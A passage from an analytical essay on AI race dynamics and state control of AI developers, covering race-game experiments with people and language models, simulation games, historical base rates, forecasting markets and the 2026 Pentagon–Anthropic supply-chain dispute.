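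Anyone keeping the records should distinguish "unknown" from "no", and correct old entries when governments release documents. They should also save copies of official pages. The Cairo Review reports that the US Commerce Department published a page about companies joining its voluntary model evaluations and took it down shortly afterwards.

Announcements can create the opposite problem by making state control look greater than it is. In July 2026, OpenAI was reportedly discussing a plan to give the US government 5% of the company. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) notes that the talks were at an early stage and that a deal might require an act of Congress. Researchers can address this problem by recording whether a measure is proposed, announced, in force or in use. They should count an ordinary power when it comes into force, and an emergency power when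 the government uses it.

A measure without legal force can still have an effect. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* describes an order that made Anthropic block access to some of its models, and a request that led OpenAI to limit a release to partners the government had approved. Both restricted who could use a new model, but only the order meets the threshold in the table. Legal force and practical effect therefore need separate entries. If companies complied with nearly every request for several years, it would be hard to argue that the government lacked the power to block releases.

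### Few states and several motives

Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so there are very few governments to observe. Comparing industries within a country provides more evidence. In 2025, besides its deals with Intel and US Steel, the US government took an effective 15% stake in the rare-earth mining company MP Materials. Other governments have made similar deals. Caixin Global's *With golden shares governments rewrite the M&A rulebook* (2026) reports that Britain obtained a golden share in Royal Mail, with a veto over moving its headquarters or tax residence, and that France secured a board seat at a subsidiary of the drug company Sanofi.

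If governments take similar powers over steel and postal companies, a stake in an AI company is weak evidence that they fear losing a race to superintelligence. If security fears do drive state control, we should expect governments to take more control over leading AI developers than over other important companies or businesses that merely sell AI products. This difference should grow as AI becomes more capable.

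A government stake in a company can have several causes. SAN contrasts the Intel and MP Materials deals, which the government linked to national security and supply chains, with the government's rescues of General Motors, Chrysler and the insurer AIG during the financial crisis. Sam Altman has presented the OpenAI proposal as a way for the public to share in the profits from AI. Kalash suggests that a company might also give up a little equity to avoid harsh regulation or a break-up.

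The terms of a deal offer some clues about the government's motive. A government that mainly wants money needs dividends but not voting rights. One that is worried about security has more reason to ask for vetoes, guaranteed access to models and control over who works on them. A rescue usually involves a failing company and a plan to sell the shares later. These clues can mislead, since the Intel stake came without board seats even though its stated purpose was strategic. Writing down the terms expected under each motive before the actual terms become public would help, though some deals will fit more than one motive.

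### Forecasts that change what governments do

A forecast of state control can help bring it about. The Cairo Review argues that when the heads of AI companies compare their technology to nuclear weapons, they strengthen the case for exceptional government powers. Chinese officials may also take these comparisons as a sign of what the US government intends. A draft bill by US Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence.

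If officials nationalise a laboratory after reading that nationalisation is inevitable, the forecast will have come true, but this won't show that a race would have led to a takeover without the forecast. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, for instance if companies respond by lobbying for laws that protect private ownership.

Forecasters could give sealed predictions to an independent organisation, which would publish them after the forecast period ends. This would stop the predictions from influencing governments but make them useless as warnings. For public forecasts, researchers can check whether officials cited them before acting. They can also test details that officials are less likely to copy, such as whether control increases first at the most capable developers or at those with the most military contracts.

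## Experiments and simulation games

Researchers can run artificial races repeatedly to check whether people behave as the models predict. The real race to build advanced AI involves only a few companies and governments, and nobody can rerun it with a different risk of disaster.

### People in a two-company race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and 340 of them finished. Pairs of participants played the Safe-or-Unsafe game from the first section, with each player running a company.

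In each round, a company that chose Safe moved forward one step, and a company that chose Unsafe moved one and a half. Two safe companies earned 1 point each, and two unsafe ones earned 2 each. If one company was safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe one earned 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds.

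The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied split the prize. Only a winner could suffer the setback that wiped out a company's earnings, so the loser kept its points even if it had chosen Unsafe. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of Unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner that chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of losing everything.

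The table shows a player's expected points in a race of average length.

| Player's strategy | Rival's strategy | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe once, then copies the rival | Always unsafe | 17 | 17 | 17 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, being unsafe earns more against both safe and unsafe rivals. At 60%, always being unsafe is a poor response to a safe rival, but a player can choose Unsafe just once and win by half a step with a risk of only about 7%. Against an unsafe rival, being unsafe too earns 27 points, while staying half a step behind earns 17. At 90%, staying half a step behind is better because the player loses the race and so avoids the setback. Fernández Domingos and Han compare four simple strategies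 and find that in equilibrium, both players are unsafe at 10% and 60%, and both are safe at 90%.

From the second round on, real players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in the 60% and 90% groups. This was less often than in equilibrium at 10% and 60%, and much more often at 90%, where a winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate had about an even chance of losing everything.

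The researchers predicted before collecting data that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but the results don't support this. The 10% group did choose Unsafe more often, but the researchers added it after the others had finished playing, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In a regression that accounts for nationality, age and other traits, the difference between the groups is not statistically significant.

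The evolutionary model behind the experiment can roughly reproduce these averages, but the version that fits best assumes that players hardly respond to earnings. In that version, a player's chance of copying someone who earned 10 points more is 52.5%, just above 50%.

### Falling behind, or copying a rival?

The claim in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis done after the predictions failed, and it is broader than the data support. If both players had been safe in the previous round, the one who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next. But if a player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead was estimated to make another Unsafe choice more likely.

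There is better evidence that people respond to their rival's last move. When a player had just chosen Safe and the race was level, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In the analysis planned in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, this ratio falls to 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may reflect pairs in which both players were reckless throughout.

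The experiment had no comparison group of people developing the technology alone, so it can't show that competition caused the risk-taking. The setback hurt only the winner, so the results also don't show how people would treat a risk to everyone.

The stakes were also small, with players receiving £2 for taking part and a bonus of up to £5. This is enough to test whether people follow simple incentives, but a company that could go bankrupt would probably study the odds more carefully, and its investors and staff would have their own views about speed.

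### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* gave this game to seven language models. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. The table shows how often five of the models chose Unsafe, along with the human results and the evolutionary model's prediction when players respond strongly to earnings.

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
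| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Of the other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time in the first five rounds, and Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time. Opus almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. It reacted to risk far more sharply than people did, although its low average suggests that it also mostly chose the safe option at 60% risk, where the equilibrium is unsafe.

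GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average in those rounds, with 54% compared with 56%, but the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what a person would do next, was the weakest of five predictors for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied much more. When the researchers sorted the first five rounds of each race into eleven common patterns, people's races covered all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two.

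The study also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither shows the steady rise in Unsafe choices that one might expect from formal models in which extra competitors make safety harder to sustain. But the payoffs and instructions also changed with the number of companies, and there were only ten races for each combination of language model, group size and risk.

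All of this is weak evidence about firms or governments, because small changes in the instructions can change how a language model plays. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, measured willingness to gamble was almost unrelated to unsafe play. With another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate of unsafe play varied from zero to about a third when the story around the game changed but the payoffs did not.

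It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. Qwen recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may be better at this, but a plausible series of moves doesn't prove it. A language model also has no money to lose and no voters or shareholders to answer to, so its choices are better evidence of how it was trained and prompted than of what a government would do.

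### Intelligence Rising

Players of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI, can regulate a company or take it over, which nobody in the experiments above could do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024.

Four teams play, usually representing the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years. A team takes up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides what AI research to pursue. It can keep either secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

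Most games had 8 to 12 players. Players came from think tanks, AI companies, insurance companies, university courses and student groups. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI risk. At least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so. The players were better informed than the general public, but few groups resembled a real cabinet.

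In most games, states competed through their companies by funding, buying from or partnering with them. Direct competition between states, which often required nationalisation, happened in "a large minority of games". Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no exact number, and they count public-private partnerships as "nationalisation". In the American partnerships, the company often kept the final say over deploying its most advanced AI, so many of these cases would count as staged control under the definitions used here.

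State control usually grew in steps. Early on, the US government team tried to persuade American companies to work with it, while the Chinese government and its company often planned their moves together without being told to. Joint organisations and partnerships tended to appear mid-game. Nationalisation came late, when the most advanced AI was close, and was more common in China. The US team very rarely used the Defense Production Act.

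This sequence closely resembles the predictions of staged control described earlier, but the facilitators' beliefs helped to produce it. When an American team tried to nationalise a company, it had to pass extra checks representing opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. If a facilitator makes nationalisation hard in the game because they believe it is hard in the United States, its rarity in the game can't confirm that belief.

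Often more than one team reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, so a single winner was far from certain. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader, as Hendrycks and colleagues would expect. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, which helps explain why leads didn't last.

No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, even though the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game and many players knew about the risks. The choice came near the end of the game, when a team that held back could lose without seeing any benefit from its caution. Some teams agreed to pause earlier in development, and those games often went better.

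### How the rules affect the results

In Intelligence Rising, AI progresses faster than the designers expected it to in reality. They chose this pace so that players would take rapid change seriously, and because a short timescale kept world politics recognisable. They later found the pace more realistic than they had intended. Even so, the games show only what players do when progress is fast. Without slower games for comparison, we can't tell from them whether a fast takeoff makes state control more likely.

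The designers also built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, and governments usually reacted too late. Governments may well react too late in reality, but the game's result is partly a consequence of its design.

The study is based on the recollections of three people who also designed the game, ran the sessions and co-wrote the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Their account is more useful as a list of moves that informed people think of than as an estimate of how often governments would make them.

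### Crisis exercises with officials

RAND runs shorter simulations called the "Day After AGI" exercises. Rich Girven of RAND reports 52 sessions, each lasting two hours and using one of nine scenarios. The sessions total more than 1,400 participant-hours. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders.

In the sessions described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players face a sudden crisis that is also a sign of progress towards transformative AI, and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. A companion report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario, in which players acted as the most senior committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response.

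These exercises test something narrower than a race. The players represent the government and recommend how it should respond to a crisis that has already happened, so some form of government action is very likely from the start. The exercises also leave out the bargaining between governments and companies that affected the result in Intelligence Rising.

Simulation games can show what kinds of powers people propose. After a scenario about AI and biological threats, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) proposed capabilities that included tracking the spread of dangerous technology, better early warning of outbreaks and more intelligence work. These would mostly help a government monitor events rather than direct them.

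Some exercises have used real officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. Such players know what their governments can do and how long it takes. But the sessions were about AI safety and cyber misuse, and each country held only one, so they provide little evidence about a race for dominance.

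A simulation could test the link between takeoff speed and state control more directly. The organisers would randomly assign each session a fast or slow takeoff, include teams for the companies, define each kind of control in advance, and use the same rules for a takeover at both speeds. This would take many sessions, because even with 52 split evenly between the speeds, and about half ending in state control, the two rates of state control would have to differ by roughly 27 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

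## Historical cases and forecasts of government control

The results of simulation games depend on rules their designers invent, so a useful check is how often governments have taken control of important technologies in the past. One exploratory study of 27.5 innovations from 1886 to 2023 found that the US government controlled 7.7 of them, or 28%.

The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways collected the cases by looking for technologies that resemble AGI in at least one of three ways: they spread through the whole economy, as the computer did; they were ambitious goals that a scientific field had openly set itself; or they had both civilian and military uses. He counts a technology as controlled if the government could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying it. Joint projects with companies can count, but regulation alone doesn't. If several groups developed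 a technology, it can count as a fraction, so the electronic computer counts as a third of a government-controlled case.

| Innovations | Number | Share under US government control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 28% | 15–47% |
| From the world wars or the Cold War | 15.5 | 35% | 16–59% |
| From peacetime | 12 | 19% | 6–48% |
| Cost over $1 billion | 8 | 38% | 14–69% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 24% | 10–46% |

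The study adjusts costs for the size of the economy at the time. The intervals come from a standard formula (the Wilson score interval), not from the study. The formula treats the cases as a random sample, which they are not, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

The differences between the groups depend on how a few cases are classified. If one of the three expensive government projects were counted as private, the government share of expensive projects would fall to 25%, almost the same as for cheap ones. Reclassifying two wartime cases would cut the wartime share to about 22%. The wartime group also covers most of the twentieth century, so anything else that changed after the Cold War could explain the gap.

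The study's figures imply about a 20% chance of US government control of AGI if the next decade is peaceful, and 30% if there is a cold war with China. Both figures are well inside the interval around 28%, so adjusting for peace or cold war adds little.

### When to measure control

One critic objected that the study codes the aeroplane as private, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the government during the Second World War. The author replied that the relevant inventors were the Wright brothers, who had no government affiliation at the time. The critic answered that, by this reasoning, AI won't be government-controlled either, because its inventors came up with neural networks decades ago with minimal government involvement.

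The critic seems to be right. For predicting who will run AI when it is most powerful, the aircraft industry of 1943 is more relevant than the Wrights' workshop of 1903. The author agreed that scoring each stage of a technology separately would be better, but didn't have time to do it.

The critic also pointed out that the study labels the decoding of the human genome as private, even though the US government started the Human Genome Project and provided much of its funding. The author expects the labels to be reasonable on average. But errors cancel out only if they go in both directions, and correcting the two labels the critic disputed would raise the share of government control from 28% to 35%.

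The choice of cases is also a problem. The list counts all of nanotechnology as one item and a single line of virus research as another, and it leaves out the gene-editing tool CRISPR. It also includes the automobile, a German invention, as a case without US government control. The 28% therefore partly measures how often important technologies came from the United States.

A newer collection avoids that last problem by including only American innovations. Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, put it together for a forecasting workshop. It has 35 cases in five overlapping categories, and the share of government-led projects varies enormously between them:

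- past AI developments: 23%
- general-purpose technologies: 40%
- dual-use technologies: 57%
- ambitious scientific and engineering projects: 63%
- megaprojects costing more than 0.1% of US GDP: 78%

Advanced AI could belong in any of these categories. If all five are equally informative, Anderson-Samways and Delaney's statistical tool gives a 59% chance that the government leads the project, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. Someone who sees AI as a megaproject will start from a very different probability than someone who expects it to develop as it has so far, and the data can't show which view is right.

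### Who paid, and who already had the technology

A base rate also hides how governments gained control. Four American cases, chosen to illustrate different routes, show why this matters for AI.

| Case | Who paid for it | Who already had it | Feared rival | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–46 | The government | Nobody | Germany | Built it and kept a monopoly |
| Railways, 1917–20 | Mostly private investors | Private companies | Germany, as a wartime enemy | Ran them, then gave them back |
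| Radio, 1917–20 | Mostly private investors | Private companies and the navy | Germany, and later British companies | Ran private stations, then gave them back |
| Laser, 1960 | A private company | Nobody | The Soviet Union | Paid for a competing project |

The Manhattan Project had cost nearly $2 billion by the end of 1946, or about 0.3% of GDP in the main war years. Companies such as DuPont ran some of its factories under government contracts. Congress then created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that owned the country's bomb material and the plants that made it. The government had paid for the bomb industry itself, so it had no existing industry to buy out.

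Private companies owned the railways when the United States entered the First World War. Wartime traffic caused severe congestion, and in December 1917 President Woodrow Wilson took control of most railways. Shareholders kept their shares, and Congress guaranteed the companies payments based on their past earnings. The government returned the railways in March 1920. The takeover was nationalisation in the sense used here because the government had direct command.

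Radio followed a similar path. The navy took over private stations in April 1917 and wanted to keep permanent control after the war, but Congress refused. The navy then encouraged General Electric to create the Radio Corporation of America, which took over the American business of the British company Marconi. The government could then work with a domestic company without owning the industry.

During the Cold War, fear of a rival persuaded the US government to pay for laser research but not to take over the industry. The Pentagon's research agency gave the company TRG about $1 million to build a laser, but Theodore Maiman at Hughes Research Laboratories built the first one with his employer's money.

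AI looks more like the railways or radio than the atomic bomb in one important way, because private capital came first. The computing hardware behind GPT-4 alone cost an estimated $780 million. A Manhattan Project for AI would have to begin with chips, models and researchers that companies already have, or spend years catching up. The federal government also had little formal control over developers in 2025. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that the only binding federal rule specifically for the most advanced AI, which required companies to share safety test results, had recently ended.

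The railway comparison has limits too. Wilson used wartime powers, and he took over physical assets such as tracks and trains. AI researchers could resign after a takeover, and it would be hard to calculate fair compensation for a company whose value depends mostly on what it might build next. The Atomic Energy Commission could control nuclear weapons by controlling a scarce physical material. RAND compared AI with four earlier technologies, including nuclear power and encryption, and noted that physical and non-physical assets are hard to govern in different ways. A government might seize a data centre fairly easily and still fail to control every copy of a model.

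### A panel's forecast

Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy to estimate the chance of a government-led project to develop "AIR-10", the first AI system that makes research on better algorithms ten times as fast. The panel assumed that someone in the United States would develop AIR-10 by the end of 2035. A project counts as government-led only if the government both decides when to start and stop development and acquires the finished system.

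The average estimate was 34%. The policy experts gave 40% and the forecasters 28%. Participants also gave ranges for what an ideal forecaster with all the available information would say, and on average these ran from 11% to 61%. The 34% divides as follows:

| Type of project | Probability |
|---|---|
| The government coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% |
| One company volunteers to do it under contract | 9% |
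| A government laboratory does it from start to finish | 4% |
| The project starts in a company and moves to a government laboratory | 4% |
| The government legally compels one company to do it | 3% |

The panel's 4% for the fourth type, which the report calls "nationalization", covers only a takeover during the final project, not the chance that the government will ever take over an AI developer. A takeover before the final project began would count as a government laboratory, and a forced merger of several companies would count as coordination. A takeover after the system was finished wouldn't count, although three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system once somebody had built it.

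Three participants thought national security, especially competition with China, made a government-led project more likely. But four expected AIR-10 to arrive too soon for a slow-moving government to organise one, and four thought the government would rather support private companies than replace them. Another four pointed out that government laboratories are far behind in computing power and talent. The panel's reasoning therefore supports the idea that rapid progress could reduce state control by leaving officials too little time to act, even if it increases the benefits of control.

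One participant noticed that none of the historical cases involved nationalisation as the workshop defined it, so base rates drawn from them may not apply to nationalisation. A government that often builds new technologies, or pays others to build them, may still rarely take over a project that a company has already started.

The panel gave a 46% chance that the armed forces or intelligence agencies would control the project if the government led it. The workshop is better evidence than most forecasts on this subject because it had careful definitions and people with relevant experience, but there were only 11 of them and their estimates didn't converge. Eight raised their estimates after seeing the historical data, but the changes were small, and their first estimates accounted for 90% of the variation in their final ones.

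### Forecasting platforms

Public forecasts on similar questions range from 12% to 78%. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* is about whichever group develops AGI first, while *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers any US AI company through the end of 2028.

On Kalshi, people trade contracts on future events for real money. Octagon AI reported the price of a Kalshi contract that pays out if the US government takes "operational control" of a private AI company or project. Manifold, a similar market that uses play money, has the questions *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* and *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029*. Another site, Coinrithm, lists *Will a top US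 AI lab be nationalized by 2030*.

| What has to happen | Probability | When | Forecasters or trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group that develops the first AGI is part of a nationalised organisation (Metaculus) | 12% | December 2024 | 69 forecasters |
| The US government takes control of any US AI company or project before 2029 (Metaculus) | 20% | November 2025 | 82 forecasters |
| The federal government takes ownership or control of a major AI laboratory before 2029 (Manifold) | 23% | September 2025 | Not given |
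| The US government takes control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030 (Manifold) | 37% | November 2024 | Not given |
| The US government takes operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 (Kalshi, from Octagon AI) | 40% | June 2026 | 419 contracts |
| "Hard" nationalisation of any leading AI company by 2030 (Manifold) | 47% | September 2025 | Not given |
| Nationalisation of a top US AI laboratory by 2030 (Manifold, from Coinrithm) | 65% | June 2026 | 39 forecasters |
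| "Soft" nationalisation of any leading AI company by 2030 (Manifold) | 78% | September 2025 | Not given |

Some of these numbers are very weak evidence. The 419 Kalshi contracts would pay $1 each, or $419 in total. Their price was 37% in March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap (2026). It fell nine points on one day in April and rose nine points two days later, and Octagon AI found no explanation for either move. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030* (2024) gave 75% for soft nationalisation and 40% for hard, but only two people had answered, so its apparent agreement with Manifold means little.

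Manifold's probability of government control of OpenAI jumped by 15 percentage points when Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*. His arguments may have been new to the traders, but the government had done nothing new. Forecasts that shift this much because of an essay are not independent evidence for its predictions.

Different deadlines explain only a small part of the spread. If the yearly risk is constant, a 20% chance over three years becomes about 26% over four. A large gap remains between the Metaculus forecast for 2029 and the Kalshi price for 2030, even though the two questions sound almost the same. Events in early 2026 may have made a takeover look more likely, or a handful of Kalshi traders may have been wrong.

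### How the wording changes the forecast

The word "any" in the Kalshi contract makes a takeover much easier to predict, because the contract would pay out even if the government took command of only one small project at an obscure company. Such a takeover would hardly affect the race to build advanced AI. The OpenAI question covers only OpenAI but, unlike the Kalshi contract, includes state governments as well as the federal government. It requires the government to have dominant, but not necessarily complete, "direct managerial authority".

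Forecasting questions about government ownership measure something different from control. Under Kalshi's rules for a contract on "taking a stake", buying ordinary shares counts, as does buying options to purchase shares later in some cases. A purchase like the one at Intel would count even if officials got no say in running the company.

The next table applies three of these definitions to invented events.

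| Event | Kalshi: a stake in the company | Kalshi: operational control | Workshop: government-led project |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government buys 5% of a leading developer, without votes | Yes | No | No |
| The army takes command of one project at a small company | No | Yes | No |
| A company volunteers to build AIR-10 under a contract that lets officials stop training and gives them the finished system | No | Unclear | Yes |
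| The government buys out and runs a leading developer the day after it finishes AIR-10 | Yes | Yes | No |

The last two rows matter most for predictions about the race. The government could gain control of the world's most powerful AI through a voluntary contract, without nationalising a company. A takeover one day after the deadline would count as private development in the workshop's forecast, even though it would be a major government intervention.

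The broad questions can still set a limit on the narrow ones. Any US government takeover of a leading American developer before 2029 would count as control of "any US AI company or project", so someone who accepts the Metaculus figure of 20% should give such a takeover a probability of at most 20%. Allowing one or two more years is not enough to reconcile that figure with the 65% forecast for a "top US AI lab". The forecasters behind the 65% figure may have had a much looser idea of nationalisation, but without published criteria there is no way to know which events they had in mind.

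## What governments have done

In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful AI models tell the government about their safety tests and large computing clusters. The order established that officials could demand information about private AI projects for reasons of national security, though it was far from a seizure of those projects, as The Cairo Review points out. Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025.

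A little over a year later, Trump's officials threatened to use the same Act much more aggressively. The table lists the main federal measures in order.

| Date | Measure | Legal force | What the government gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's reporting rules | Binding until January 2025 | Sight of safety tests and computing clusters |
| February 2026 | Threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic | None, since officials never carried it out | Bargaining pressure |
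| February–March 2026 | Federal ban on Anthropic and two "supply chain risk" designations | Binding, though a court later struck down one designation | Power to shut out a supplier |
| 2 June 2026 | Order on reviewing models before release | Voluntary for developers | An early look at new models |
| 5 June 2026 | Directive on military use of AI | Addressed to government agencies | A framework for getting advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers |
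| June 2026 | Restriction on Claude Fable 5 | Binding for about two weeks | Power to block access to a model |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Voluntary | Promises of audits and internal controls |
| 4 October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Advisory | Recommendations due in early 2027 |

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

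Anthropic's terms for military users came to allow offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only written terms, because Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude.

In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

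On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a legal category for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he issued two formal designations of the company as a supply chain risk under separate statutes, which Anthropic (2026) distinguishes in its appeal brief. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received this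 label before.

Trump also threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic didn't help during the phase-out. This came close to directing the company, but in his post he cited no law that would compel it to keep working, and Anthropic had already offered to help with a handover.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found Hegseth's two threats inconsistent, because one implied that Claude was vital to national security and the other that it was a danger. The threats make more sense as bargaining, since both put pressure on Anthropic to comply. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close". By April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA were already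 deploying it.

Military demand explains why the Pentagon wanted unrestricted access, but not why it tried to cut Anthropic off from its other customers. Hegseth had told the company that many other vendors raised no such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the same time. The department could have let the contract end. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a company that had criticised them. Fear of China hardly features in the reasons the department gave for the designation.

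The dispute also suggests that a government has less need to command a developer when it can choose between several. If one company pulled far ahead during a takeoff, the Pentagon could no longer replace it with a more willing competitor, and would be more tempted to use the Defense Production Act. This is a guess from a single case, but race models could include the effect if they treated the government as a customer.

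### Two courts reach different conclusions

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts in March. On 27 August, Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the statute behind one of the designations.

The technical evidence favored Anthropic. The company showed that it could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the department and its cloud providers tested each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, but argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was likely to appeal.

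The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took a different view of the other designation and in April refused to suspend it while the case continued. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the judges weighed limited financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the military considered necessary (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

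Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. They let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, but they don't support the total boycott that Hegseth announced. Government lawyers had already backed away from the boycott. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* lists their assurances in the California case, including that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

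The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could matter more than the ban itself. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority read "manipulate" in the statute to mean arrange, operate or control. On that reading, the law applies because of what a supplier does to its product, regardless of motive. Anthropic argues that this turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that could be used against any government contractor. If the interpretation stands, the Pentagon could exclude any developer whose models refuse lawful military tasks, and so influence how companies design their models. A developer could avoid that influence by giving up government business.

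On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing in its case against the Pentagon's blacklisting. Its lawyers accuse the court of overlooking evidence of retaliation (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). A think tank aligned with Trump urged the court to refuse, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Companies' warnings can therefore be used to argue for state power over them. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

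### The review that Trump scrapped

On 21 May 2026, Trump planned to sign an order on government review of new AI models, but he called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks had phoned to argue that the order's 90-day review window would slow American laboratories in their competition with China.

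On 2 June, Trump signed a nearly identical order with a shorter window. Developers may submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The government tests them against classified benchmarks and keeps the results confidential. The order rejects any licensing system.

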